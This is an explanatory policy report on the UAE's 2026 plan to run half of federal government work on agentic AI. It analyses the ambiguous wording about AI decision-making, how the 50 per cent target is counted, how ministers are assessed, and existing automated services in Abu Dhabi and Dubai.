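# The UAE's plan to run half of its federal government on agentic AI

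## The April 2026 announcement and how UAE government works

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula. On 23 April 2026 its Cabinet announced the Agentic AI Project, a plan to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI by April 2028. Agentic AI is artificial intelligence that carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using other software as it goes, instead of only answering a question. An AI agent is one such system with a particular job.

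Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the Prime Minister and the Ruler of Dubai, one of the seven emirates, announced the plan at a Cabinet meeting he chaired. He presented it as a directive of the President, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan. The official English account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, describes redesigning government policies and procedures around what AI can do, to cut costs and deliver services faster. Ministries and other federal bodies will adopt the technology in phases, with continuous assessment of the results, before a wider rollout. Over the plan's two years, the government will also assess ministers and directors general on how fast and how well they adopt it. Sheikh Mohammed promised training for all federal employees and said the UAE's government would be the first in the world to do this on a large scale.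 The account contains no budget and no list of the services that would go first.

Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a Vice President and Deputy Prime Minister who also heads the Presidential Court, oversees the project. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, chairs the taskforce that has to carry it out. Five days after the announcement, the Prime Minister renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, with Sheikh Mansour as chair, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. The council reviews the policies and draft laws that federal bodies submit and advises the Cabinet on them. It now also supervises the spread of AI through federal work, so it presses ministries to automate while vetting their proposals.

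Al Gergawi's taskforce seems to have changed its name twice. On 20 May, *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026), in the newspaper Aletihad, gave his title as chairman of the project's Executive Committee. A month later, Aletihad's *New government work model strategic directive to realise leadership's vision* (2026) gave it as chairman of the National Committee for the Agentic AI Project, the committee name officials were still using in August.

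The Cabinet also made some less prominent decisions at the April meeting that affect whether the plan can work. An agent that handles an application needs correct records from several offices. The Cabinet approved one policy that makes digital records the official source of core data, and a second under which government collects a piece of data once and then shares it among federal bodies, emirate governments and private companies. It also adopted a single federal code for service design to replace the separate approaches that ministries had followed.

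### Which government does what

The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, the highest authority in the country. According to the business magazine MEED, they elect a President and a Vice President from among themselves for renewable five-year terms, and the President appoints the Prime Minister, who leads the Cabinet. By custom, the President is the ruler of Abu Dhabi and the Prime Minister is the ruler of Dubai. Under the rules in the UAE Government's *The Federal Supreme Council*, substantive decisions need the agreement of five of the seven rulers, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, so each of these two emirates has a veto.

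The Federal National Council, a parliament of sorts, has 40 members. An electoral college chooses half and the emirates appoint the rest. The Executive Affairs Authority's *Government in the United Arab Emirates* calls it a consultative body. No elected chamber had to vote on the 50 per cent target.

Each emirate has its own government below the federal one. Article 3 of the constitution, in UAE Legislation's *The Constitution of The United Arab Emirates*, leaves to the emirates every matter that the constitution does not assign to the federation. Abu Dhabi, for instance, has an Executive Council under its Crown Prince, with departments that answer to it. The April plan covers ministries and federal entities, but the headline of The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) could lead a reader to think it covers the work of every public office in the country.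 Residents get a good deal of what they need from the state through their emirate.

Tax is the simplest case. The Federal Tax Authority administers, collects and enforces federal taxes across the country, including a 5 per cent value added tax, excise taxes and a tax on company profits, according to the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Federal Tax Authority*.

Residency is more complicated. Visa applicants in six emirates apply to a federal body, the Federal Authority for Identity, Citizenship, Customs and Port Security (ICP), while applicants in Dubai apply to a separate directorate there (UAE Government, 2026). That directorate still works under federal law. According to Digital Dubai's *Residency, Passport and National ID*, the ICP also issues the compulsory identity card, the Emirates ID, to Dubai's residents.

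The emirates handle most traffic matters. Each has a traffic authority that registers vehicles, although owners can often reach it through the federal Ministry of Interior's app (UAE Government, 2026). In Dubai, they use the emirate's Roads and Transport Authority.

Each emirate's economic department also registers trade names and issues business licences, but some trades first need approval from a federal ministry. The UAE Government's *Steps to start a business on the mainland* gives examples such as driving schools and car rental, which need approval from the Ministry of Interior, and legal consultancies, which need it from the Ministry of Justice. A federal agent could therefore handle one approval in a procedure otherwise run by Sharjah or Ajman.

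Someone opening a restaurant in Dubai would get the trade licence and the delivery van's registration from Dubai's own offices. The cooks' residence visas would come from Dubai's directorate under federal law. Only the identity cards and the tax account would come from bodies that are clearly federal, and so clearly covered by the 50 per cent target.

### Twenty years of digital services

The government presents agentic AI as the next stage of about two decades of digital work. It began with eGovernment, which put forms and payments online, and then offered services on mobile phones. Next it introduced UAE Pass, a national digital identity that people use to log in to services and sign documents. A later programme, Government Services 2.0, introduced proactive services, which an office starts using data it already holds, without waiting for the person to apply.

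In 2017 the UAE government appointed Omar Al Olama as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence and launched a national AI strategy that runs to 2031. In 2020 it set up a ministry for AI, the digital economy and remote work. By the time of the April 2026 announcement, the Cabinet was already using AI in its own work. *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government*, a Middle East AI News article that its publisher says AI helped to write, describes a system that tracks more than 150 million data points a month on the performance of government bodies and produces over 50,000 "proactive insights" a year. In April 2025 the Cabinet had also approved a system that tracks the effects of laws and recommends amendments. Its promoters forecast that it would speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent.

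### What makes software agentic

Official and press definitions of agentic AI vary in how informative they are. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches new initiative to transition Dubai's private sector* defines it as "self-executing and self-leading" AI, which is not very helpful, since an agent still gets its goal from whoever installs it. The National defines it as AI that can make decisions and pursue specific goals with limited supervision, which is closer to ordinary technical usage. *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed* (Ibrahim, 2026) contrasts agentic AI with earlier chatbots and basic automation.

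For example, a company that has paid more value added tax on its purchases than it collected on its sales can claim the difference back, and someone at the tax authority has to settle the claim.

A chatbot can tell the company's accountant which documents to send, but the accountant still has to send them and an officer has to read them.

A fixed-rule program also checks that the tax number exists and that the columns add up, in the order a programmer set. It rejects any claim with an empty box and treats identical claims identically. When an invoice arrives in a form the programmer did not foresee, the program stops or handles it incorrectly.

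An agent starts from the goal of settling the claim. It reads the invoices, notices that one is missing and writes to the company to ask for it. Once the company replies, the agent looks up the shipment in the customs records and works out the refund. The AI model chose these steps for this claim rather than following a preset sequence, and it may choose different ones for the next. This lets an agent cope with untidy paperwork, but it also means nobody can predict its next step from a list of rules.

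Whether a system is agentic is separate from whether it makes the final decision. The agent in this example might pay the refund itself, or it might pass a file to an officer to decide. A fixed-rule program can also make final decisions without being agentic. For example, people who renew a driving licence more than a month late owe 10 dirhams (a little under three US dollars) for each month of delay, according to the UAE Government's *Getting a driving licence*. A simple program could impose that fine based on the dates, without an official's involvement.

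### Four degrees of delegation

So it helps to ask separately how much the office leaves to the software. The four-step scale below is specific to this report, and the UAE government does not use it. The example is again the tax refund.

1. **The software informs.** It puts the claim, the invoices and the customs record on one screen. The officer works out what the company is owed.
2. **The software recommends.** It proposes to refund 9,000 dirhams of the 10,000 claimed and gives its reasons. The officer decides, and then carries out the decision.
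3. **The software acts after a person approves.** It prepares the payment and the letter to the company, and sends both once the officer has agreed.
4. **The software decides and acts alone.** The money moves, or the refusal goes out. An officer hears of it later, perhaps only because the company complains.

The third and fourth degrees are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper, because an officer who approves four hundred refunds in a morning is hardly deciding any of them. The degree also applies to a particular decision, not to a whole system. The same agent may handle a small matter at the fourth degree, such as asking the company for a missing invoice without anyone's approval, but only recommend whether to pay the refund.

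### What the April wording would hand over

In his first sentence in the official account, Sheikh Mohammed promised to turn half of government over to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". Taken literally, that is the fourth degree for both, because the software makes the decisions and carries them out. A moment later he said that AI would be the government's "executive partner to support decisions". That phrase describes the second degree at most, because it leaves the decision to someone else.

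A sentence between the two covers most of the scale. The Prime Minister said AI models can monitor changes and provide analyses (the first degree), offer recommendations (the second), manage operations (which could mean almost anything) and run a series of actions "without human intervention" (the fourth). But he was describing what the technology can do today, not what a ministry will allow it to do. No phrase in the account refers specifically to the third degree, in which software waits for an official's approval. He also said "People come first", but that concerns the purpose of government and leaves open who signs off on decisions.

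Sheikh Mohammed made a stronger claim in a short English post on X the same day. He wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes, and improves in real time" and will "accelerate decisions", according to Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026). The verb "decides" puts the post at the fourth degree. "Accelerate" would fit any of the four, since an official with a better file also decides faster. In a longer version of his message, apparently a translation from Arabic, the partner again only supports decisions, although the models are "self-executing" (Emirates247, *50% of government services to run on AI in 2 years*, 2026).

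The announcement left AI's role in decisions ambiguous, and reporters interpreted it differently. Sharjah 24's *UAE to deploy Agentic AI across 50% of government within 2 years* (2026), which credits the state news agency WAM, describes AI as "making decisions" without human intervention. Al Amir's *UAE to move 50% of government services to AI within two years* describes it as "supporting decision-making".

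The two official phrases are partly compatible. An agent could carry out a long chain of small steps unaided and still leave the final ruling to an official, which would fit both "autonomous execution" and "support decisions". But the first phrase also describes the decision-making as autonomous. One reason to take this stronger wording seriously is that the Cabinet's existing AI was already producing insights and recommending changes to laws. If the plan meant only the first and second degrees, it would extend existing practice, and it would be odd to call it a new model of government.

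Later official language leans slightly the other way. The announcement of the renamed council referred to "more autonomous" execution and decision-making, a comparative absent five days earlier, and to using AI to "strengthen" decision-making. In August, at a workshop on the project attended by more than 100 federal officials, the official Huda Al Hashimi used the slogan "Human leads, AI enables", according to the news agency ANI's report *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). As a description of who decides, the slogan suggests the third degree at most, but none of these phrases binds a ministry to a particular degree for a particular decision. The April wording would cover both an agent that gathers papers for a visa officer and one that refuses the visa.

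## What the 50 per cent target counts and how it is measured

The April announcement also did not make clear what the government would count. Sheikh Mohammed spoke of half of "sectors and services". In the same Dubai Media Office account, the official description added operations to the list, and the headline mentioned only sectors. A service is something a person or company applies for, such as a tax registration. An operation can be work the public never sees, such as paying a ministry's suppliers. A sector is presumably a whole field of government, such as health, though the account lists none.

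### How the unit changed between April and November

On 12 May Al Gergawi briefed the Prime Minister on progress. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) first gives the target as half of "sectors and services" and later as half of "processes and services". It describes the software as capable of "making decisions independently".

Six days later the Cabinet approved a framework that assigns each ministry and federal entity its role. Each body forms a team under its minister or head, made up of the senior staff in charge of services, operations, digital transformation and AI. These teams must convert "at least 50 per cent" of federal services and operations, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The new wording omits sectors and makes 50 per cent a minimum. It is unclear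 whether each body must convert half of its own work or the government only has to reach half overall, which would let a fast ministry make up for a slow one.

At the same meeting the Cabinet approved a list of services for Phase One of the project. The published account lists four categories of services (for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public) but no individual services. Sheikh Mohammed said the first package would contain "service bundles", meaning groups of related services that people can obtain together.

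On 20 May Al Gergawi presented the project to more than 400 senior officials at a retreat in Abu Dhabi. He divided it into five tracks, two of which had their own 50 per cent target, Aletihad reported. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Secretary General of the Cabinet, leads the track that is to convert half of "institutional operations", with teams for human resources, finance, procurement and internal audit. Mohammed bin Taliah, an assistant minister, leads the track that is to convert half of government services. This is the most demanding version of the target, because the government could not make up for a shortfall in public services by automating more of its internal operations. Later announcements went back to a single figure.

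The August workshop introduced a smaller unit, the task. It launched the project's strategy track, which covers seven areas, including policymaking, forecasting, the organisation of government bodies and the country's competitiveness abroad. Most of this is the work of planning departments. Aletihad's *UAE federal government officials attend agentic AI conversion workshop* (2026) gives the overall target as half of "operations, services and tasks". The military magazine Al Jundi used two other wordings in one article, *Strategic Government Workstream Enhances Readiness to Deploy Agentic AI and Support Decision-Making*. Some of this variation probably comes from translating Arabic press releases, so a new term doesn't necessarily mean a change of policy. Still, a task is much smaller than a service, and a single visa application can involve a dozen tasks.

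Officials at the workshop also discussed how to identify and classify each federal body's strategic tasks, and which to convert first. Neither account gives the classes or says which tasks an agent may decide by itself. A course for government bodies at ADGM Academy, the training arm of Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, shows one way to classify tasks. Participants break a service into steps and mark each step as suitable for automation, for "human augmentation" or for people only. With a visa application, the software might check the passport's expiry date, help an officer compare the applicant's work history with the job, and leave a refusal on security grounds to the officer. Automation here corresponds roughly to the fourth degree of delegation, and augmentation to the first three. If the federal committee published its classes and the share of tasks in each, outsiders could see how much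 decision-making the government had handed to agents.

On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy for the project. According to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, the target is to move half of "operations, services and procedures" to models "supported by" agentic AI. That phrase is looser than the Prime Minister's promise in April of autonomous execution and decision-making. An officer who reads an agent's summary and then rules on a tax refund is supported by agentic AI, so the November wording would let a ministry count a service at the second degree, or even the first.

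### What would count as a converted service

None of these announcements defines a converted service. The closest to a definition is in a design guide that the National Committee for the Agentic AI Project issued in August. The guide is meant to turn services into ones that understand users, respond to their needs and complete requests on their behalf, according to the Arabic newspaper Emarat Al Youm's *دليل موحد لتصميم الخدمات الحكومية بالذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* (2026). The official portal's summary, the UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), adds that the assistant carries out only authorised actions and that a person helps when needed. In October the government opened a laboratory where ministries can develop such services, according to Emarat Al Youm's *حكومة الإمارات تطلق مختبر تطبيق الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد في الخدمات الحكومية* (2026).

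That description would be a fairly strict test. A chatbot that only answers questions about visas would fail it, because the resident would still have to fill in the form. But the description concerns the applicant's side of the process. An agent could collect the papers, submit the application and report on its progress while the officer who rules on it works exactly as before. The description also fits internal operations badly, since no customer requests an audit.

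The government is preparing a separate test for the software. At a workshop on the technology track, officials described a self-assessment, based on technical and operational criteria, that will help determine whether a system qualifies as agentic AI. Al Hammadi's *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* does not list the criteria. Such a test would help stop ministries relabelling old fixed-rule programs as agents. It would not settle when a service has changed enough to count, because a ministry could install a genuine agent that only sends reminders. The term "self-assessment" also suggests that each body would judge its own software while having a target to meet.

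The project's first deadline for individual bodies was similarly loose. Zawya reported that at an early workshop for more than 300 participants from 50 federal entities, each body had to choose one service or operation and launch it within 90 days. The 90 days had three phases: choosing the service, designing the new version and planning the implementation. The last phase covered application requirements and "initial execution plans", so a body could finish on schedule without a working agent.

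### Half of services, half of transactions or half of the work

The choice of unit can change the result greatly. The official accounts of the target give no total for federal services, so the example below uses invented figures for a ministry with ten services, a million transactions a year and 240,000 hours of staff time spent on them.

| Type of service | Number of services | Transactions a year | Staff time for each | Staff hours a year |
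|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine renewals | 2 | 800,000 | 3 minutes | 40,000 |
| Rarely used permits | 5 | 10,000 | 1 hour | 10,000 |
| Complicated applications | 3 | 190,000 | 1 hour | 190,000 |

If the ministry converts the five rarely used permits, it will have converted half of its services and can report that it met the target. But those permits account for only 1 per cent of its transactions and about 4 per cent of its staff time, so few people outside the ministry would notice the change.

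If the ministry converts the two renewals instead, agents would handle 80 per cent of its transactions, and most of the public would deal with an agent. But the ministry would have converted only 20 per cent of its services, and those services took up about 17 per cent of staff time.

Converting the three complicated services would affect 79 per cent of staff time, but would count as 30 per cent of services and 19 per cent of transactions. These services would also be the hardest to convert well, because they are the ones in which officers use judgement.

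Each choice passes 50 per cent on one measure but not on the other two. A minister under pressure to report a number quickly would have good reason to count services and start with the little-used permits. Officials at the early workshop seem to have seen this problem, at least when choosing where to start. Their criteria included an operation's volume, frequency and annual transactions, as well as how many people benefit and who they are. They also considered readiness, such as whether a body had documented its procedures and kept its data up to date. These criteria favour the busy renewals, but they only guide which services come first, so a ministry could still report its final result as a share of services.

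Bundling services also changes the percentage. If the ministry merges its five permits into one service, it has six services instead of ten. The same conversion then counts as one service in six, or 17 per cent, although the agents and the applicants are the same. Splitting the renewals by type of document would have the opposite effect. For the final percentage to mean much, the government would have to fix the list of services before counting began and publish it.

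### The other targets in the strategy

The November strategy has three further numerical targets besides the training of federal employees.

One target is to cut the time needed to carry out operations and develop strategies by at least 50 per cent. This is more ambitious than becoming 50 per cent faster. A ten-day procedure would have to take five days, whereas a 50 per cent increase in speed would cut it only to about six days and sixteen hours. The target's meaning also depends on whether "time" refers to the applicant's wait or the employee's work. If an application spends nine days in a queue and an employee works on it for forty minutes, an agent that removes the queue could meet the target without saving any labour.

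Al Gergawi had set much steeper goals in May. The strategy track was to make complex decisions ten times faster and improve the accuracy and quality of decisions by 100 per cent. The November figures cover operations and strategies rather than complex decisions, so they may not replace the May goals. No one has explained how the two sets relate.

The second target is to improve "the quality and accuracy of government outputs" by 90 per cent, which is hard to interpret. For example, an office that issued 100,000 decisions a year and got 5 per cent of them wrong would make 95,000 correct decisions and 5,000 incorrect ones.

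- If the number of correct decisions has to rise by 90 per cent, the office would need 180,500 correct decisions out of 100,000, which is impossible.
- If errors have to fall by 90 per cent, it could make only 500 mistakes a year. Its accuracy would rise from 95 to 99.5 per cent.
- If the office has to go 90 per cent longer between mistakes, it would make one error in 38 decisions instead of one in 20. That leaves about 2,630 mistakes.
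- If the aim is simply to reach 90 per cent accuracy, the office could make 10,000 mistakes, twice as many as now.

The second reading is the most sensible, and achieving it would be remarkable. The May goal would then mean no errors at all, which no large office has managed. Perhaps officials have in mind a composite score that combines accuracy with measures such as customer satisfaction. Such a score could rise by 90 per cent if it started low enough. In any case, the government would need to know its present error rate. The official account of the strategy includes no baseline for accuracy or time, so nobody outside the government can check either target.

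The third target is to run at least 90 per cent of agentic models and systems within secure government infrastructure. This is a share of the AI systems, so meeting it doesn't require any particular amount of automation. An entity with ten agents could keep one elsewhere, for example on a company's servers. As with services, counting systems doesn't account for their size, so the one agent outside might handle more personal data than the other nine.

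### When the two years end

On 23 April 2026, the Prime Minister set a "defined timeline" of two years. Counting from that day, the deadline is 23 April 2028, a little over sixteen months from early December 2026.

Later statements made the deadline less clear by repeating the two-year phrase without a starting date. Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026), published in June, has 2028 in the headline but "within the next two years" in the text, which would mean June 2028. Khalil (2026), in *عمر العلماء*, reports that Al Olama, the AI minister, said on 14 October that AI agents would deliver half of federal services over the next two years. Taken literally, that means October 2028. In late November Gokulan, in *UAE's next AI leap*, still wrote that the transformation would happen "within two years". The government portal uses "by 2028", which could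 mean before that year starts or before it ends.

None of these statements announces an extension. Officials and reporters most likely kept copying the April slogan, so the government should still be held to April 2028. But the vaguer wording could let it say it had met the target by 2028 even if it reached 50 per cent in September of that year, five months after the deadline.

### The 75 per cent target

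A higher figure, 75 per cent, has also circulated, but it applies only to the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court. It comes from a workshop in Dubai on 19 June for 600 of their employees.

Haitham Al Rais, the secretary-general of the National Committee, presented the ministry's plan to convert 75 per cent of its operations, services and specialised functions. Shamsa Al Falasi, a director at the Presidential Court, passed on Sheikh Mansour's instruction to convert 75 per cent of the Court's services within two years. Aletihad's report gives the two-year period for the Court's target and no separate date for the ministry's. Both percentages refer to the bodies' work, not to a number of agents to be installed.

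These are the offices of the two men in charge of the project, so the higher target may be intended as an example to the rest. They are also unusual in that much of the ministry's work consists of strategies, policies and internal support. The agents shown at the workshop helped the Cabinet with its operations, planning and legislation. Success at such tasks would be little evidence of how well an agent would handle thousands of visa applicants whose documents are in several languages.

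### How the government assesses ministers

In April the Prime Minister, Sheikh Mohammed, tied the target to an assessment of both government entities and the people who run them. The criteria include speed, understanding of the technology, and skill in using AI tools to create new ways of working. He also listed "quality of implementation" in his post on X on the day of the announcement, as reported by Khaleej Times. The published versions of the announcement give no weights for these criteria and no penalty for a poor result.

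There is a reasonable case for judging ministers on speed. A minister who introduces an agent takes the blame if it fails, while the benefits go mostly to applicants who may never know who was responsible. Without pressure to act, many ministers would wait for someone else to go first. Delay in one body also holds up others. An agent at the tax authority that needs customs records is useless until the customs authority makes them available, so a common deadline gives both bodies a reason to act. The Prime Minister also planned a phased rollout with continuous assessment, which should in principle give officials a chance to catch problems before they spread.

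The government can measure speed sooner than quality. It can see that a service has gone live on the day of launch, but it learns of a wrongly refused permit only when the applicant complains, and some applicants never do. A minister judged mainly on speed would tend to choose easy services, as in the invented ministry above, and would be reluctant to withdraw an agent that had already counted towards the target. Removing an official's approval from a procedure would also make it faster, so a decision could move from the third degree of delegation to the fourth without anyone having argued that it should.

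Ranjan, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly that public bodies should establish which decisions they can fully automate, which need human review and which must stay with people. Ranjan also recommended auditing models continuously after launch, because of the risk of bias in a population with as many languages and cultures as the UAE's. A ministry that followed this advice would launch later than one that skipped it, and would keep paying for audits that did not raise its percentage.

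The May framework makes the problem worse because the ministers and heads of entities whom the government is assessing also lead the teams that set the targets and the indicators for judging the transformation. Even honest leaders will be tempted to choose whichever defensible way of counting gives the highest figure. The National Committee may check the figures centrally, but the published framework does not describe an outside audit.

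The project does have one small incentive to focus on results rather than early launches. In June the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs created an award for its three best AI agents, judged on "measurable impact", and the Presidential Court has a similar one. Ministers could be assessed in the same way. If a service counted only after it had run for six months, for example, and only if the ministry published its error rate and the number of decisions that officials later reversed, a minister would gain little by launching too early. The six-month wait would also leave ministries less time, since a service would have to be working by October 2027 to count in April 2028.

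## Services in Abu Dhabi and Dubai that already act without an application

The federal plan had a working precedent in Abu Dhabi. The emirate's app for public services, TAMM, has a feature, AutoGov, that completes renewals and payments before the user asks. It went live on 14 October 2025, six months before the Cabinet announced the 50 per cent target. The launch release from Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2025), which runs TAMM, lists licence renewals, utility payments and routine healthcare appointments among AutoGov's tasks. Counterpoint Research's *Counterpoint Conversations* (2025), based on an interview with TAMM's director general, Mohamed Al Askar, adds car registration and the national identity card.

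### How AutoGov handles a renewal

An earlier version of TAMM already warned users when an Emirates ID or driving licence was about to expire or a payment was overdue, according to the Department of Government Enablement. For expiry warnings, the app needs the date from the office that issued the document. AutoGov seems to start from the same dates but also acts on them. Wesam Lootah, the department's head of digital government, said in an interview with Yovchev (2026), in *TAMM & AI in Government*, that AutoGov detects an approaching renewal, checks that the user is eligible and coordinates with the offices involved. A routine medical appointment has no expiry date, so the cue must come from somewhere else, perhaps an interval in the user's preferences.

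AutoGov pays what people owe "without being asked", according to Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026). That is true of each payment, but the user has to agree at the start. "I enter my preferences, give my consent, and then I forget about it," Ruba Al Hassan, a director general at the department, said of car registration in Rashid (2026), *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*. She also said that AutoGov is optional. The arrangement resembles a direct debit, in which a customer lets a company collect future bills without approving each one, except that AutoGov also renews official documents in the user's name. A renewal can depend on facts that have changed since the user gave consent. In the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, the public motor insurer handles this by having drivers who pay automatically complete an eligibility declaration, according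 to SGI's *Vehicle FAQs*.

According to AutoGov's launch release, users can set preferences and customise the automation, but the release does not explain how to withdraw consent or whether doing so would stop a payment already under way. The process for automatic vehicle registration in the US state of Utah is clearer. Its one-page form, in a copy hosted by Formize, has separate boxes for enrolling, cancelling and changing bank details.

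TAMM pays parking fines, among other things, sometimes before the user asks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life*. This saves trouble when the fine is correct. If it is wrong, the driver may learn of it only from a bank statement, and then has to recover the money instead of contesting the fine before it is paid. Separate settings for separate tasks would be useful, since someone might reasonably want automatic renewals but prefer to approve each fine before TAMM pays it.

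Licensed clinics and hospitals in Abu Dhabi must, with some exemptions, join Malaffi, an exchange that held 3.5 billion clinical records by August 2025. The emirate's rules let them share records through it without a patient's written consent. Rashid found it unclear what permission the government needs before AI uses those records, or whether patients can refuse AI analysis and still let their doctors see the records. Agreeing to automatic bookings in TAMM would not obviously settle either question.

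Counterpoint Research estimates that AutoGov saves only two minutes per task, the time a person might need to complete the service in the app. The larger benefit is that people don't have to remember when a task is due. A driver on AutoGov, for example, should never owe the monthly fine for late licence renewal. Ahmed Tamim Hisham Al Kuttab, the department's chairman, made this case before the launch in Al Kuttab (2025), *How government can continue serving Abu Dhabi's growing, savvy population effectively*, where he asked why governments still expect people to remember when their driving licence expires.

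Renewing a car's registration used to involve more than 12 services and procedures, including paying fines and choosing insurance, the TAMM executive Aisha Al Marzooqi said in Al Bayan's *تطوير منصة «تم» بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). She said a driver now tells TAMM's AI assistant that the registration needs renewing, and the assistant identifies the car, shows any fines and offers a list of insurers. AutoGov would have to do the same without the conversation, so the driver must either choose an insurer in advance or accept one that the software picks. That choice could matter more than the two minutes to someone who wants the cheapest cover each year.

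### What the operator's figures cover

TAMM offered just over 1,100 services when AutoGov started. By August 2026 it offered 1,199 and had 4.6 million users, 3 million of them active, according to Gulf News' *Unified platform drives instant services, high satisfaction and major cost savings*. The department supplied all these numbers and has an interest in how they look. They cover the whole app, and the Gulf News breakdown doesn't list AutoGov separately, so it doesn't show how many people have turned the feature on or how many renewals it has completed.

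Some of the department's percentages make AI's share of the work look larger than it is. Lootah told Yovchev that TAMM processes more than 17 million transactions a year and completes 96 per cent of them "autonomously". But according to figures in Gulf News, AI assisted with only 187,400 of 55.5 million transactions, about one in 300. (The article gives that total for the first half of 2026, but also puts the annual volume at 18 million, so the total probably covers about three years.) "Autonomously" therefore most likely means that the user finished online without help from an employee, which is possible with ordinary web forms.

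In its review of 2025, the Department of Government Enablement said that TAMM resolves 95 per cent of requests through AI, which probably refers mostly to chat. Gulf News figures show that the assistant passed under 3 per cent of its interactions to a human. It held 7.4 million conversations and processed 180,000 transactions, or roughly one for every 40 conversations, so most people seem to be asking it questions.

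### Photo reports that only the resident can close

TAMM also lets residents report faults such as a broken streetlight by sending a photo. AI analyses the picture, the app sends the report to the responsible office, and the office makes the repair. Al Askar told Axios that the office is not allowed to close the request until the resident confirms. That requirement may be a later addition, because he didn't mention it when he described the process in The Gulf Indians' *AI assistant launched for 800 government services in Abu Dhabi*. In that description, the user received a photo of the finished work and the case closed.

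The rule is a good safeguard against an office closing cases early to improve its figures, because the person who complained makes the final check and has no reason to make the office look good. It suits streetlights because anyone can see whether the lamp is on, but an applicant for a building permit would find it much harder to judge whether an engineer had assessed the plans correctly. The rule also needs an exception for residents who never reply, or finished repairs will pile up in the list of open cases.

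### Dubai's services

Dubai's General Directorate of Residency and Foreigners Affairs announced an AI platform named Salama on 24 February 2025. The directorate says residents can use it to renew their own visas or those of their dependants in less than two minutes, according to Emirates 24|7's *"GDRFA Dubai" Launches "Salama" for Residence Renewal in Less Than Two Minutes* (2025). Economy Middle East reported that one applicant finished in a few seconds at the launch, but a rehearsed demonstration is weak evidence of how long a difficult case would take.

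Salama still requires a very short application. The resident logs in, for instance with UAE Pass, and the system identifies them and displays their dependants. The resident then selects the renewal and pays on the same platform. Arabian Business' *UAE residence visa* presents this as a way to avoid visits to service centres. The resident consents to each renewal by selecting and paying for it, so there is no standing instruction to cancel, but a resident who forgets to log in gets no renewal.

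Salama may nevertheless make more of the decision than AutoGov does. If the two minutes run until the visa is issued, Salama must approve simple renewals by itself, because an officer could hardly read a file in that time. If they cover only the submission, an officer could still decide the case afterwards.

On 3 December 2026 Salik, which operates Dubai's road tolls, began automatically renewing toll exemptions for people with disabilities. Many disabilities are permanent, so making people reapply served little purpose. An eligible person can register their own vehicle or a close relative's, according to The National's *Salik makes toll exemptions automatic for People of Determination* (2026). Al Bayan reports that more than 21,000 people with disabilities benefited from Salik's services and initiatives in 2026.

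Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority added agentic AI to its chat assistant, Mahboub, in October. A driver can now pay fines, confirm their identity through UAE Pass and renew a registration in one conversation, according to Emirates 24|7's *RTA upgrades Mahboub with Agentic AI* (2026). As with TAMM's assistant, the driver has to start the conversation.

Dubai also began two broader programmes in 2026. In May its Crown Prince, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, launched an initiative to move private businesses to agentic AI. In October Dubai launched an accelerator for the public sector, which starts by assessing possible uses across 33 government entities. Neither launch by itself gave residents a new service.

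### Where these services fall on the scale

A user's consent doesn't lower the degree of delegation. AutoGov needs the resident's permission, but if no official looks at the renewal, the office has still delegated the whole decision. The placements below are estimates based on how each service works.

| Service | What starts it | Who does the office's part | Probable degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGov renewal | A due date, after earlier consent | Software checks eligibility and renews | Fourth |
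| TAMM photo report | A resident's photo | Software chooses the office, employees make the repair | Fourth, for the routing only |
| Salama visa renewal | A resident logs in | Software, at least for processing the request | Fourth if no officer reviews it, otherwise third |
| Mahboub registration renewal | A driver's message | Software takes payment and renews | Fourth |
| Salik toll exemption | The end of the exemption period | Software extends it | Fourth |
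| Patient information for doctors | A consultation | Software organises the record, the doctor decides | First |

Most of these fourth-degree renewals leave little to decide. If the fee is paid, the record is clean and the insurance is valid, an officer would have no good reason to refuse. Abu Dhabi delegates less where the work needs judgement. More than 10,000 of its physicians use AI to see patient information, but they still make the diagnosis. AI also monitors more than 625 road cameras for hazards and alerts municipal teams. At the emirate's customs authority, a system helps employees focus on shipments that need extra scrutiny, according to *Abu Dhabi to showcase more than 80 AI projects at GITEX 2026* (Rasheed, 2026). Abu Dhabi's pilot with OpenAI, which checks food import applications against written rules, is a step towards harder decisions.

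### Agentic AI or scheduled automation

Counterpoint Research calls AutoGov an agentic assistant. Software is agentic when an AI model chooses the steps. Acting without a prompt, as AutoGov does, isn't enough, because a bank's standing order does that too. A programmer could fix the steps of a simple licence renewal in advance, so that thirty days before expiry the program checks for unpaid fines, takes the fee and issues the licence. Lootah's outline of the sequence is consistent with a fixed program like this. So is the number of offices involved, since a fixed program can query five databases as easily as one.

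AutoGov deserves to be called an agent if it resolves problems that would stop a scheduled program. If the insurer has stopped covering that model of car, for example, or the name on the policy differs by one letter from the name on the licence, a scheduled program would stop and send an alert. An agent might find another insurer or write to the first one for a correction.

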